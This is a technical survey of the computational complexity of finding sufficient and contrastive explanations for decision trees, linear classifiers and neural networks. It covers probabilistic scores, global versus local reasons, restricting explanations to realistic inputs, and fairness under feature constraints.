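An algorithm can compute any score for a decision tree exactly by summing over its leaves, so only the search can be hard. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that the search is hard even when all inputs are equally likely. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest δ-sufficient reason, whichever δ we fix. Under the same assumption, no single such algorithm finds a subset-minimal reason for every δ, which is more surprising because greedy deletion easily finds one at δ = 1. The paper leaves open whether subset-minimal reasons are also hard to find for a single fixed δ.

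Below δ = 1, greedy deletion can stop too early. Consider a model with three features that outputs 0 exactly when two of them are 1. At (1,1,1) the output is 1, and the scores are as follows:

- all three features fixed: 1
- any one or two features fixed: 1/2
- no features fixed: 5/8

For δ = 5/8, deleting any one feature from the full set lowers the score below δ, so greedy deletion returns all three features, even though the empty set would have been enough. In general, showing that a set is subset-minimal may require checking all its subsets, not only those with one feature fewer.

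The proof starts from a formula that joins conditions with "and", where each condition is an "or" of at most two variables or their negations. Some of the variables already have values. Arenas and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to decide whether we can remove some of these values without lowering the expected number of conditions satisfied when the variables without values are set at random. They then build a tree whose score equals the expected share of satisfied conditions.

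Kozachinskiy extends the approximation result to trees. For every ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a tree with a (1 − ε)-sufficient reason of at most $n^{\varepsilon}$ features from a tree in which every ε-sufficient reason has at least $n - n^{\varepsilon}$ features. With a million features and ε = 0.1, the algorithm would have to distinguish a tree where fixing about four features keeps the output the same with 90% probability from a tree where even 10% probability requires fixing all but about four.

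The trick of replacing each variable with 20 features fails here, because it is easy to find out whether a tree ever outputs 1. Kozachinskiy's tree instead tests one randomly chosen part of a formula. This produces only a small difference in score, so the tree repeats the test on fresh features until the difference is large. The repetition makes the tree slightly larger than polynomial. The result therefore assumes that no algorithm can decide in slightly more than polynomial time whether a formula can be true, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

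The search remains easy for some trees. If the subtrees of a tree share only a few features with the rest of it, dynamic programming finds even a smallest reason in polynomial time. Greedy deletion finds a subset-minimal reason if the model is monotone, meaning that turning a feature on never changes the output from 1 to 0. For an input with output 1, deleting a feature whose value is 0 never lowers the score. Once those features are gone, further deletions never raise it, so the algorithm cannot stop before it reaches a subset-minimal reason. Arenas and colleagues also translate the search into a formula and report that general-purpose solvers can handle practical cases.

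In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel relax the definition further for linear classifiers by adding a tolerance ε, and show how to compute the resulting reasons efficiently.

### The average over all inputs

Bassan and colleagues define the global score in their 2026 paper as the average of the local scores:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[v_x(S)\bigr],$$

where x comes from the same distribution as z. A set is a global δ-sufficient reason if this average is at least δ.

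To see what the average measures, sort all inputs into groups that agree on the features in S. In one group, let $p_c$ be the probability of output c. A random input x from the group has output c with probability $p_c$, and a second random input z from the same group then has the same output with probability $p_c$. The chance that the two outputs agree is the sum of the squares $p_c^2$. Averaging over the groups gives

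$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x_S}\Bigl[\,\sum_c \Pr\bigl(f(z) = c \mid z_S = x_S\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

With no features fixed, all of the lender's applicants are in one group. The model approves three quarters of them, so the score is 9/16 + 1/16 = 0.625. Fixing the debts splits the applicants into two groups. The model approves everyone without debts, for a score of 1, and half of those with debts, for a score of ¼ + ¼ = ½. The average score is 0.75.

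| Fixed features | Local score at (1,1,0) | Global score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| {1} (debts) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| {2} (income) | 1 | 0.75 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 |

The global score never falls when we add a feature. The new feature splits each group into parts, and each $p_c$ for the whole group is a weighted average of its values in the parts. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so splitting can only raise the sum. For a yes/no feature t and two possible outputs, the gain is

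$$v(S \cup \{t\}) - v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x_S}\bigl[\,2P_1P_0\,(g_1 - g_0)^2\bigr],$$

where $P_1$ and $P_0$ are the probabilities that t is 1 or 0 within the group, and $g_1$ and $g_0$ are the approval rates in the two parts. For debts alone this is 2 · ½ · ½ · (½ − 1)² = 1/8.

Knowing about the debts still lowers the score by 0.25 for applicants with debts and an income, because it makes their approval look less likely. It raises the score by 0.25 for each of the other three types of applicant, so the average gain is 0.125. Bassan and colleagues prove that the gains outweigh the losses for any distribution and any number of outputs, and for continuous as well as yes/no features.

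Greedy deletion therefore works globally for every δ. If deleting each feature on its own takes the score below δ, deleting several cannot bring it back up. For decision trees with independent features, an algorithm can find a subset-minimal global reason in polynomial time by computing the global score from pairs of leaves. The corresponding local problem is NP-hard even when all inputs are equally likely. Both results use the same score and the same kind of distribution, so the difference in difficulty comes from explaining one output rather than the whole tree.

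The theorem was published without experiments. Yang's *On the Computational Tractability of Probabilistic Global and Local Sufficient Explanation* (2026) describes earlier work on global probabilistic reasons as purely theoretical and develops practical methods for trees and circuit-based models. *Computing probabilistic explanations for ML models* (2026) presents algorithms for local and global reasons in decision trees, decision lists and decision sets.

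The strict global problem is easy because it has only one minimal set, but the relaxed problem can have several. For δ = 0.75, {1} and {2} are both minimal global reasons for the lender, and their overlap, the empty set, scores only 0.625. The number of minimal sets can also be enormous. In a majority vote of 101 features with all inputs equally likely, the global score depends only on how many features we fix, and it rises with each one. If we set δ to the score of 51 features, every set of 51 is minimal, just as it was for a single unanimous vote. Greedy deletion finds a minimal set, but not necessarily a smallest one.

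### Features that reinforce or replace one another

To get closer to a smallest set, Bassan and colleagues look at how the gain in score from fixing one feature depends on the features already fixed. A score is supermodular if this gain never shrinks as more features are fixed, and submodular if it never grows. Fixing the lender's income raises the global score by 0.125 on its own and by 0.25 once the debts are fixed, which is consistent with a supermodular score.

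The global score is supermodular whenever the features are independent. Before we fix income, having debts lowers the approval rate by ½. After we fix it, debts lower the rate by 0 for people with an income and by 1 for people without one. With independent features, the effect before fixing income is always the average of the effects after. The gain in score from fixing debts depends on the square of the effect, so it is larger after income is fixed, when the average of the squares is ½, than before, when the square of the average is ¼.

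If features depend on one another, one can substitute for another. In an example from Bassan and colleagues, a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores a correlated feature $x_2$. The probabilities are 0.4 for (0,0), 0.2 for (0,1), 0.1 for (1,0) and 0.3 for (1,1). Fixing $x_2$ alone raises the score from 0.52 to 0.60, because $x_2$ carries information about $x_1$. If $x_1$ is already fixed, the score is 1 and the gain from fixing $x_2$ falls from 0.08 to 0.

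The local score follows neither pattern. At (1,1,0), fixing the lender's income raises the score by 0.25 on its own and by 0.5 if the debts are already fixed. At (0,1,0), it raises the score by 0.25 on its own but adds nothing if the debts are already fixed.

Contrastive reasons also have a global score, the probability that the output changes when we keep the features outside S and redraw those in S. This equals $1 - v(\bar S)$, so it is submodular when the features are independent. For the lender, the output changes with probability 0.25 if we redraw only the debts, 0.25 if we redraw only the income, and 0.375 if we redraw both.

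Submodularity helps because of a classical result by Laurence Wolsey about building a set greedily, which means starting with the empty set and repeatedly adding the element with the largest gain. If the score is submodular and never falls as elements are added, the resulting set is larger than the smallest possible one by at most a logarithmic factor. Bassan and colleagues apply this result to global contrastive reasons and a related one to global sufficient reasons.

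### Networks and finite datasets

For a neural network, even computing the score is hard, because exact counting is #P-complete. Bassan and colleagues therefore replace the distribution with a finite dataset, such as a sample of the training data, in which every data point is equally likely. They state three results for networks, and the same ones for groups of trees that vote:

- An algorithm can find a subset-minimal global reason, sufficient or contrastive, in polynomial time. This holds for every type of model that produces its outputs in polynomial time.
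- Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal local reason, even for a dataset with one point.
- If the features are also independent, greedy addition finds global reasons within a constant factor of the smallest, for a dataset of fixed size. Locally, no bounded factor is possible.

Their appendix, however, fills in the missing features in different ways. The algorithm for subset-minimal global reasons follows the definition of the score. For each data point x, it finds the data points that agree with x on S and counts how many have the same output as x. This takes only one run of the model per data point and a comparison of all pairs.

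The proof that the local problem is hard uses a dataset containing only the all-zeros input and explains the output at the all-ones input. These inputs differ on every feature, so the score in the definition is undefined for any non-empty S. The proof instead takes the features in S from the all-ones input and the rest from the all-zeros input, then runs the model on the mixture. Finding an S smaller than the full feature set that keeps the output the same then amounts to satisfying a formula.

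The two halves of the comparison use different scores. With matching, if the input is a data point, the local problem is easy at δ = 1, the value the hardness proof uses. Fixing more features leaves fewer matching points, so a set that works keeps working when we add to it, and greedy deletion succeeds. The proof does not show whether the local problem with matching is hard for smaller δ.

Using splicing for both halves would not restore the comparison, because the global score could then fall as more features are fixed. Suppose a dataset contains the two points (0,0) and (1,1), and a model outputs 1 when its two features are equal. With no features fixed, every mixture is a data point, so the score is 1. With one fixed, half of the mixtures are (0,1) or (1,0), so the score is 0.5. With both fixed, the score is 1.

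| How the features outside S get their values | Exact global score for a network | Can the global score fall? | Where Bassan and colleagues use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From data points that match x on S | Polynomial time | No | Algorithm for subset-minimal global reasons |
| From any data point, spliced with x | Polynomial time | Yes | Local hardness proofs, test for redundant features |
| Each feature drawn separately from the dataset | #P-hard | No | A possible meaning of "independent" in the approximation results |

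### One feature that identifies every data point

Matching can give a perfect score to a feature the model ignores. Suppose the lender's dataset includes an application number. No two data points share a number, so each point matches only itself, and the number alone scores 1 for any model. Greedy deletion at δ = 1 may return {application number} or {debts, income}, depending on how it breaks ties, and both are subset-minimal reasons by the definition. If we drew applicants from the whole population and the numbers carried no information, the number alone would score 0.625, the same as the empty set.

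Timestamps or incomes recorded to the cent have the same effect, and so do combinations of coarser features. Three features with 100 values each have a million combinations. If 1,000 data points are spread evenly over these, almost every point has its own combination, so the three features score nearly 1 whatever the model computes. The polynomial-time theorem is correct, but on such data the resulting explanation reflects the dataset rather than the model.

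Independent features would prevent this, but a finite dataset rarely has them. A dataset's features are exactly independent only if it contains every combination of their values, which takes at least $2^m$ data points for m features that vary. A million points therefore allow at most 19 such features. An algorithm could then find a smallest reason exactly by trying every set of features, since there are no more sets than data points. The approximation results don't help either, because their constant factor grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, and returning all m features already stays within such a factor. Without independence, finding a smallest global sufficient reason on a dataset is hard, since at δ = 1 it is the hitting set problem again.

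We could also read "independent" as drawing each feature separately from its values in the dataset. A dataset containing only the all-zeros and all-ones inputs then gives all $2^n$ binary inputs equal probability. The global score is supermodular and never falls as features are added, but computing it exactly for a network is #P-hard, so the algorithms no longer run in polynomial time.

The more detailed formula for sufficient reasons fails even when all inputs are equally likely. Take a model with twelve yes/no features that outputs 1 when exactly one of the first two is 1, or when the other ten are all 1. Fixing the first two gives a score of 0.999. Fixing only one of them doesn't raise the score, because whether exactly one of the two is 1 still depends on the other, while fixing any of the ten raises it slightly. For δ = 0.99, greedy addition therefore picks all ten before the first two,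 and ends with twelve features instead of two. With 100 features in place of the ten, it ends with 102.

The formula gives a bounded factor for both models. Its proof treats a feature as redundant if fixing it alone gains nothing, which is wrong for the first two features here. If each of them is very slightly more likely to be 1 than 0, fixing either one alone gains a tiny amount, but the outcome is the same. Greedy deletion does find the pair, because deleting any other feature loses almost nothing.

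For contrastive reasons, Wolsey's result does apply when the features are independent. Bassan and colleagues also argue that, on datasets with dependent features, no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better than a logarithmic factor. Their proof turns each set in a covering problem into two data points that differ exactly on that set and get different outputs. One point can be changed into the other only when all the features in the set are free to vary. The score of a feature set S therefore counts the sets that S contains, whereas the covering problem counts the elements that the chosen sets cover, so the proof as written does not establish the bound.

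The claim that no bounded approximation factor is possible for local explanations holds for contrastive reasons under splicing, because it is NP-hard even to tell whether such a reason exists. The claim is too strong for sufficient reasons, because the full set is always sufficient and is at most n times as large as any non-empty reason. The proof shows only that it is NP-hard to tell whether a smaller set is also sufficient.

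Bassan and colleagues mention avoiding the problems of small datasets by using nearby data points instead of exact matches, or by training a generative model to fill in the missing features. An algorithm would then have to estimate the scores from samples, so it could misjudge whether a set's score is above or below δ. They leave open how much error greedy deletion can tolerate before its result is no longer minimal.

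## How does ignoring unrealistic inputs change the difficulty of explaining one output?

A strict sufficient reason has to guarantee the output for every completion, including completions that never occur. For example, a decision tree might sort images of handwritten digits into zeros and ones. There are about 10²³⁶ possible images of 28 × 28 black or white pixels, and nearly all of them look like noise. A set of pixels may determine the output for every real zero and one but still not be a sufficient reason, because some noise pattern in the other pixels changes the output. The explanation then has to include extra pixels only to rule out noise.

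Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem of explanations. It also affects practical tools that test a set of features by mixing values from different inputs. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (*Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, 2025) argue that unrealistic mixtures can make these tools give the wrong answer about whether a set is sufficient, and they train networks to output their own reasons instead. Amir, Bassan and Katz (*Hard to Explain*, 2024) leave the model as it is and consider only realistic ways to fill in the remaining features. This can shorten the smallest sufficient reason and never lengthens it, but it can make that reason much harder to find.

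### Counting only realistic completions

Amir and colleagues call the set of realistic inputs the context. They assume that a second model π, the recognizer, outputs 1 on the inputs in the context and 0 on all others. A restricted sufficient reason S at x has to guarantee the output only for completions that the recognizer accepts:

$$\text{for every } z:\quad \text{if } \pi(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = 1, \text{ then } f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x).$$

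S is a restricted contrastive reason if changing its features can produce a realistic input with a different output:

$$\text{there is a } z:\quad \pi(z_S; x_{\bar S}) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ f(z_S; x_{\bar S}) \neq f(x).$$

The restricted counting query asks how many completions are realistic and change the output.

Suppose the lender's website accepts applications only from people with a steady income. Then (0,0,1) and (1,0,1) never occur, and six realistic inputs remain. For the applicant (1,1,1), who has debts and a steady income and applied online, the answers change as follows:

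| Query at (1,1,1) | All completions | Realistic completions |
|---|---|---|
| Subset-minimal sufficient reasons | {2} | {2} and {3} |
| Smallest change that flips the output | {2} | {2,3} |
| Necessary features | 2 | none |
| With only the debts fixed, how many completions change the output? | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 |

Everyone who applied online has a steady income, so applying online now guarantees approval, even though the model ignores how people apply. Removing only the income would create an applicant who can't exist, so a realistic change must also change how the person applied.

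If a set of features guarantees the output on all inputs, it still does when unrealistic inputs are ignored, and a smaller set may then be enough. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) use rules such as "only women can be pregnant" to describe which inputs are realistic. They prove that every ordinary minimal reason contains a minimal reason under those rules. The smallest change to the input that changes the output cannot get smaller, and no such change exists if every realistic input gets the same output.

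Testing whether a feature is necessary still takes little compute. We flip the feature and run both models, and it is necessary exactly when the new input is realistic and gets a different output. Features meet this condition less often than when unrealistic inputs also count. For example, suppose a model stores a person's region as several yes/no features, exactly one of which is 1. Flipping any one of them gives an impossible person, so none of them is ever necessary.

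Greedy deletion also still works, because a restricted sufficient reason stays sufficient when a feature is added. The hard part is checking each set of features, which is coNP-complete when the recognizer is a neural network, even if the model being explained is a small decision tree.

### As hard as explaining the recognizer

Adding a recognizer cannot make a query easier in the worst case, because a recognizer that accepts every input leaves the query unchanged. The main theorem of Amir and colleagues is that a restricted query is also at least as hard as the same unrestricted query about the recognizer, however simple the model we want to explain.

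To see why, suppose we want to explain a neural network h at the input x, but we only have a program that gives restricted explanations of decision trees, with networks as recognizers. We can make that program explain h:

1. Build a tree that outputs 1 on x and 0 on every other input. It needs a single path that tests all n features.
2. Build a recognizer that accepts the inputs on which h gives a different output than it gives on x. If h(x) = 0, this is h itself. If h(x) = 1, it is h with its output negated.
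3. Ask the program to explain the tree's output at x.

The tree's output on every other input differs from its output on x, so the program only has to determine which inputs are realistic. The realistic inputs are the ones that change the output of h, so the restricted explanations of the tree are exactly the ordinary explanations of h.

When h is the lender's model and x is the applicant (1,1,0), the recognizer accepts only the two types of applicant the lender rejects, (1,0,0) and (1,0,1). The smallest realistic change to the tree's input is {2}, which is also the smallest change that turns the lender's approval into a rejection.

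A linear classifier would work in place of the tree, since "$x_1 + x_2 - x_3 \geq 2$" holds only for (1,1,0). The theorem requires that the type of model can single out one input and that the type of recognizer allows negation. Trees, linear classifiers and networks meet both requirements.

Oddly, the recognizer in this construction rejects x, so the program has to explain the output on an input that supposedly never occurs. For networks, we can fix this by adding a few units so that the recognizer also accepts x. The explanations stay the same because x does not change the tree's output.

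Here are the results of Amir and colleagues when the recognizer is a ReLU network:

| Query for one output | Decision tree, unrestricted | Decision tree, restricted | Linear classifier, unrestricted | Linear classifier, restricted | ReLU network, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features flip the output? | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
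| How many completions change the output? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The restricted columns are identical to the column for networks. The difficulty increases most for linear classifiers, where finding a smallest sufficient reason goes from a short greedy calculation to a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem.

The unrestricted algorithms for trees rely on a list of features from each leaf with the opposite output. With a recognizer, a leaf counts only if some realistic input reaches it. The tree alone doesn't show whether one does, and finding such an input means searching through the inputs of the recognizer, which is a neural network.

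### Folding the recognizer into the model

Restricting explanations to realistic inputs leaves the complexity classes for ReLU networks unchanged because a single network can combine f with π, the model that identifies realistic inputs. Suppose f(x) = 1, and let g be the model "f, or not π". It outputs 0 only on realistic inputs where f outputs 0, which are exactly the inputs that can refute a restricted sufficient reason. So the ordinary explanations of g at x are the restricted explanations of f at x. If f(x) = 0, the model "f and π" serves the same purpose. A network can compute either combination with a few more units than f and π have together.

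For the lender's online applicant (1,1,1), g outputs 0 only on (1,0,0). Fixing either the income or the channel at 1 excludes this input, so the ordinary minimal reasons for g are {2} and {3}, as in the restricted column for that applicant.

This also explains why the restricted queries for trees and linear classifiers are no harder than the network queries. A network can simulate a tree or a linear classifier, so either can be combined with a network recognizer into one network.

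Amir and colleagues call a type of model self-aligned if we can always combine a model f and a recognizer π of that type into a single model of the same type in polynomial time. Neural networks and decision trees are both self-aligned. To build "f and π" from two trees, we replace every leaf of f that outputs 1 with a copy of the tree for π, then delete any test that the path has already made. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each give a tree with at most a million leaves. Restricting a tree's explanations with another tree therefore leaves the queries in the same complexity classes.

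The paper states this result for free decision diagrams, but it fails for them unless P = NP. The published proof deletes repeated tests one path at a time, which can take exponential time in a diagram. Darwiche and Marquis, in *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2011), report that it is NP-complete to decide whether two such diagrams both output 1 on some input. We can turn this problem into a restricted query by using one diagram as the model, the other as the recognizer, and an input where the model outputs 0. A realistic change can flip the output exactly when both diagrams output 1 on some input. Without a recognizer, we can find the smallest change that flips a diagram's output in polynomial time, so combining the recognizer with the model must be hard. The result does hold for diagrams that all test their features in the same order, because we can combine two of those in polynomial time.

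Linear classifiers are not self-aligned either, unless P = NP. Amir and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change becomes NP-complete when the recognizer is also linear. Take the weights 3, 5 and 8 and an input where all three features are on, for a total of 16. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 for totals of at least 12 and the recognizer accepts totals of at least 11. To flip the output, a realistic input must have a total of exactly 11, and turning off the second feature achieves this. If both thresholds are one point higher, the total has to be exactly 12. No selection of the weights adds up to 12, so no realistic change flips the output. Asking whether any realistic change exists is therefore the subset sum problem again. (The published proof uses the same idea, but its recognizer rejects the target total itself, so the thresholds here differ slightly.)

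Together, the two classifiers isolate a single total, which one threshold cannot do. If an algorithm could always combine them into one linear classifier, the easy method for finding the smallest change would solve subset sum. As with the global queries, dynamic programming makes the problem easy again if the weights are small whole numbers.

### Contexts simpler than a network

How much difficulty the restriction adds depends on how complicated the context is. The simplest kind gives each feature its own range, so that an age, for example, cannot be negative. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes a training method that uses altered inputs as explanations and limits each feature in tabular data to a range based on its mean, standard deviation and extreme values. Such ranges add almost no difficulty, because the algorithm for trees can skip leaves outside them and the greedy method for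 linear classifiers can still find each feature's worst value. But separate ranges cannot exclude impossible combinations, such as an online applicant without an income.

Cooper and Amgoud exclude unrealistic inputs by allowing only the inputs in a dataset. With m data points and n features, checking a sufficient reason then takes time proportional to mn, and finding a subset-minimal one takes time proportional to mn², including for neural networks. The smallest change to x that alters the output is also easy to find, because it leads to the data point with a different output that differs from x on the fewest features. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is still hard, because it is again the hitting set problem.

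The resulting reasons may fail on inputs outside the list. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a classifier that separates mammals from other animals. It labels a mouse a mammal because it milks its young, and an eagle a non-mammal because it lays eggs. Both reasons can hold for every animal in a dataset, but they conflict for a platypus, which lays eggs and milks its young. Reasons that hold for all realistic inputs cannot conflict this way, because the classifier would have to give the platypus two outputs.

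### Reasons that only restate a constraint

Ignoring unrealistic inputs removes pixels that are in an explanation only to rule out noise, but it can also add features the model never uses. The reason {3} for the online applicant is correct, since every realistic online applicant gets approved, but it describes the website's rules rather than the model's. Cooper and Amgoud call such reasons superfluous.

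When only realistic inputs count, one output can have an enormous number of minimal reasons. Suppose a model outputs the value of feature 101, and in every realistic input this feature is 1 exactly when at least 50 of the other 100 features are 1. If all the features are 1, then {101} is a minimal reason for the output, and so is every set of 50 of the other 100 features. That makes about 10²⁹ minimal reasons, and all but one leave out feature 101, the only feature the model uses.

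Cooper and Amgoud address this by comparing which realistic inputs each reason covers. A reason covers the inputs that share its feature values, so {2} covers all four types of realistic applicant with a steady income, while {3} covers only the two who applied online. Their definition discards a reason if another sufficient reason for the same output covers all the same inputs and others. This leaves {2} for the online applicant and {101} in the larger example.

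Testing whether a reason survives this comparison is Π₂ᵖ-complete in general. Dropping features one at a time is no longer enough, because the better reason may share no feature with the one we are testing, as {2} shares none with {3}, so the test has to consider every other candidate. Finding a surviving reason takes at most n tests, because each failed test gives a better reason to test next. When the context is a dataset, the comparison takes polynomial time, but it only compares coverage within that dataset.

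The extra work matters for fairness. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, call a decision fair if at least one surviving reason for it contains no protected feature, such as gender. In one of their examples, a model decides on bonuses using gender and whether an employee has taken three months of parental leave, which by law only women can take. Suppose the model refuses a bonus to every woman, including one who has taken the leave. The usual test for bias changes only her gender, but a man who has taken the leave is impossible, so the test finds no bias. "She took the leave" is a restricted sufficient reason without a protected feature, so the decision looks fair. But "she is a woman" covers more employees and displaces that reason, so no reason without a protected feature survives and the decision is unfair.

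Ignoring the constraints can also mislead in either direction. In another example, a model offers free training to people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave. When the constraints are ignored, the only minimal reason for an offer is that the person is unemployed and not on maternity leave, which includes a protected feature. But only employed people can be on maternity leave, so being unemployed is enough by itself, and the decision is fair.

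A third example is an adoption agency that uses three features: whether the child has the same race as the first parent, whether the child has the same race as the second, and whether the parents have the same race as each other. The agency accepts a couple if the child matches both parents, or if the child matches neither and the parents match each other. For a family of one race, the ordinary minimal reason is that the child matches both parents, which Cooper and Bousdira treat as legitimate. But if any two of the three features are true, the third must be true too. Among the combinations that can occur, the agency therefore accepts a couple exactly when both parents have the same race, which discriminates against mixed couples.

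Some of these reversals depend on constraints that connect protected features with unprotected ones. Cooper and Bousdira prove that if no constraint connects the two, a decision that has a fair reason when we ignore the constraints still has one when we apply them.

### Relying on the recognizer

The theorems take the recognizer as given, but building one is difficult. Amir and colleagues note that modeling which inputs occur is often harder than the original prediction task. A small decision tree may be enough to tell images of zeros from images of ones, while telling images of either digit from all other possible images may take a large generative network. An easily explained model with a neural network as its recognizer is therefore a likely combination in practice, and restricting explanations to realistic inputs raises the difficulty most for that combination.

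A trained recognizer also makes mistakes. If it accepts some noise, a restricted sufficient reason still holds for all real inputs but may contain more features than it needs. If it rejects inputs that do occur, the reason may fail on one of them, and the explanation won't show this. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the recognizer, which may be less reliable than the network being explained. Amir and colleagues suggest that approximations designed for particular contexts might lower the complexity, but they leave this open.

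The recognizer also classifies each input only as realistic or unrealistic. An input that occurs once in a million cases can refute a sufficient reason as well as a common one can, and an input slightly too unusual for the recognizer has no effect. Sufficiency scores avoid this cutoff by weighting each completion by its probability.

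## Does the global advantage survive on realistic inputs?

For neural networks and decision trees, the smallest global reason is easier to find than the smallest local one because there is only one minimal global reason. This advantage disappears on realistic inputs. The proof of uniqueness combines parts of two inputs into a third, which may be unrealistic. Without uniqueness, an algorithm again has to search through sets of features, and the global problem becomes as hard as the local one.

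A global sufficient reason on a context (the set of inputs that a recognizer π accepts) has to determine the output only among those inputs:

$$\text{for every } x \text{ and } z:\quad \text{if } \pi(x)=\pi(z)=1 \text{ and } x_S = z_S, \text{ then } f(x)=f(z).$$

A global reason for all inputs also meets this condition, so a context can never make the smallest global reason larger.

### Two features that always agree

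Suppose a model outputs $x_1$, and $x_2$ equals $x_1$ in every realistic input. The context then contains only (0,0) and (1,1), a pair that Simas also uses. Either feature alone determines the output, so {1} and {2} are both minimal global reasons. Their overlap is the empty set, which is not a reason.

The uniqueness proof fails here because taking the first feature from (0,0) and the second from (1,1) gives (0,1), which never occurs. Changing one feature at a time doesn't work either, because every route from (0,0) to (1,1) passes through an input outside the context.

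A minimal global reason can remain unique even when some combinations of feature values never occur. When the lender's website accepts only people with a steady income, {1,2} is still the only minimal global reason. But if the branches also serve only people without a steady income, income and application channel always agree. An applicant's debts and application channel then determine every decision, even though the model ignores the channel, so {1,3} is as good a reason as {1,2}.

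This weakens what an auditor can conclude. If every combination of features is possible and gender is missing from the minimal global reason, the model doesn't use gender. When a context rules out some combinations, a model could output gender and still have a minimal global reason without it, as long as some other feature always agrees with gender. Cooper and Amgoud discard superfluous local reasons by comparing their coverage, but that doesn't help here. At every realistic input, the reason that uses gender and the reason that uses the other feature cover the same inputs, so neither displaces the other.

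Duplicate features can also make the number of minimal global reasons grow exponentially. If a table records each of 50 yes/no facts twice, and the model depends on all 50, a minimal global reason contains one copy of each fact, so there are 2⁵⁰ of them, or about 10¹⁵. They are all the same size, so finding a smallest one is still easy. The search gets hard when minimal reasons differ in size.

Adding one input can leave only one minimal reason. If (0,1) joins the context of (0,0) and (1,1), {2} fails because (0,1) and (1,1) share the second feature but have different outputs, 0 and 1. That leaves {1} as the only minimal reason. The explanation may therefore depend on whether the recognizer accepts one rare input. Simas proves that the minimal set is unique when every combination has positive probability, but may not be when some have probability zero. He also warns that a combination missing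 from a sample may still have positive probability.

### Four smallest reasons in four rows

The smallest global reasons can be hard to find even when the context is a short list of inputs. Here is a dataset with six features:

| Input | Output | Features that differ from 000000 |
|---|---|---|
| 000000 | 0 | |
| 110000 | 1 | 1, 2 |
| 011100 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 000111 | 1 | 4, 5, 6 |

A global reason must distinguish the first row from each of the others, so it needs at least one feature from each of the lists {1,2}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}. No single feature is on all three lists, so the smallest reasons are the pairs {2,4}, {1,4}, {2,5} and {2,6}. Two reasons with three features, {1,3,5} and {1,3,6}, are also minimal.

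Bassan and colleagues used these lists to illustrate their duality between local and global explanations. No function on all 64 combinations of six features can have exactly these lists, but a function on just these four inputs has them, because the inputs between 000000 and 110000 are missing.

In general, a context has exactly one minimal global reason when every list contains a list with a single feature. Otherwise, some list L has two or more features and no shorter list inside it. For any feature i in L, the set of i and all the features outside L includes a feature from every list, because a list it missed would lie inside L and be shorter. Greedy deletion reduces this set to a minimal reason that contains i and nothing else from L. Each feature in L gives a different minimal reason, so there are at least as many minimal reasons as features in L.

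Any collection of lists can arise from a dataset. We give the all-zeros input the output 0, and for each list we add an input with ones on that list and the output 1. Finding a smallest global reason on a dataset is therefore the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. In the six-feature example, the model can be as simple as the rule "at least one feature is 1", which a linear classifier can compute. Over all 64 possible inputs, the only minimal reason for that rule is the full set of six features.

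Researchers who study learning from data knew this problem long before anyone used it to explain models. Chen, Hong and Wang (1997) proved in *The Minimum Feature Subset Selection Problem* that selecting the fewest features when learning from examples is NP-hard. In rough set theory, a method for analyzing tables of data, a reduct is a minimal set of columns that still determines the label. Simas credits a 1985 paper by Wong and Ziarko with the result that finding a small reduct is NP-complete, and a 1992 paper by Skowron and Rauszer with the lists of differing features.

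The link to learning also explains why finding the smallest global reason requires a search. On any context, S is a global reason exactly when some function of the features in S matches the model on every realistic input. For example, {2,4} is a reason because the rule "$x_2$ or $x_4$" reproduces all four rows, and {1,4} is one because "$x_1$ or $x_4$" does too. The function may give any output on unrealistic inputs, so the search is for outputs on those inputs that let as few features as possible matter. If every input is realistic, the model already determines all the outputs, so there are none left to choose.

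For the same reason, building the recognizer into a network, as Amir and colleagues do for local explanations, doesn't work for global ones. To explain one output, we can assign that output to every unrealistic input, so those inputs don't affect the explanation. A global explanation has to cover both outputs, and no fixed output for the unrealistic inputs is harmless for both.

Simas found several minimal reasons on real data for the decision tree that classifies digits from sixteen image blocks. The held-out images gave 510 distinct inputs. Comparing inputs with different predictions produced 21,203 distinct lists, and nineteen remained after he removed those that other lists made unnecessary. He then tried all 65,536 sets of blocks and found nine minimal reasons. The five smallest contain eleven blocks each.

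On all 4¹⁶ inputs the tree needs fifteen blocks, but some of those inputs don't look like handwriting. If the context were all plausible images, including the held-out ones, the smallest reason would have between eleven and fifteen blocks. Finding it would require a recognizer for plausible images.

### Turning a local question into a global one

On a dataset, checking a set of features is easy and only the search is hard. If a neural network defines the context, checking is hard too. A short construction shows that the global problem is then at least as hard as the local one. Suppose we want the smallest sufficient reason for a network f at one input x, but only have a program that finds smallest global reasons on a context.

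1. Build a recognizer that accepts x and every input on which f gives a different output than it gives on x. This takes f itself and a few extra units.
2. Ask the program for the smallest global reason for f on this context.

All accepted inputs except x have the same output, so two accepted inputs can have different outputs only if one of them is x. A set S is therefore a global reason on the context exactly when it is a local sufficient reason at x, meaning that no input with a different output from x agrees with x on S.

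The recognizer for the lender's applicant (0,1,0) accepts that applicant and the two types the lender rejects, (1,0,0) and (1,0,1). The applicant differs from these types on the feature lists {1,2} and {1,2,3}, so the minimal global reasons on this context are {1} and {2}. These are also the applicant's minimal local reasons.

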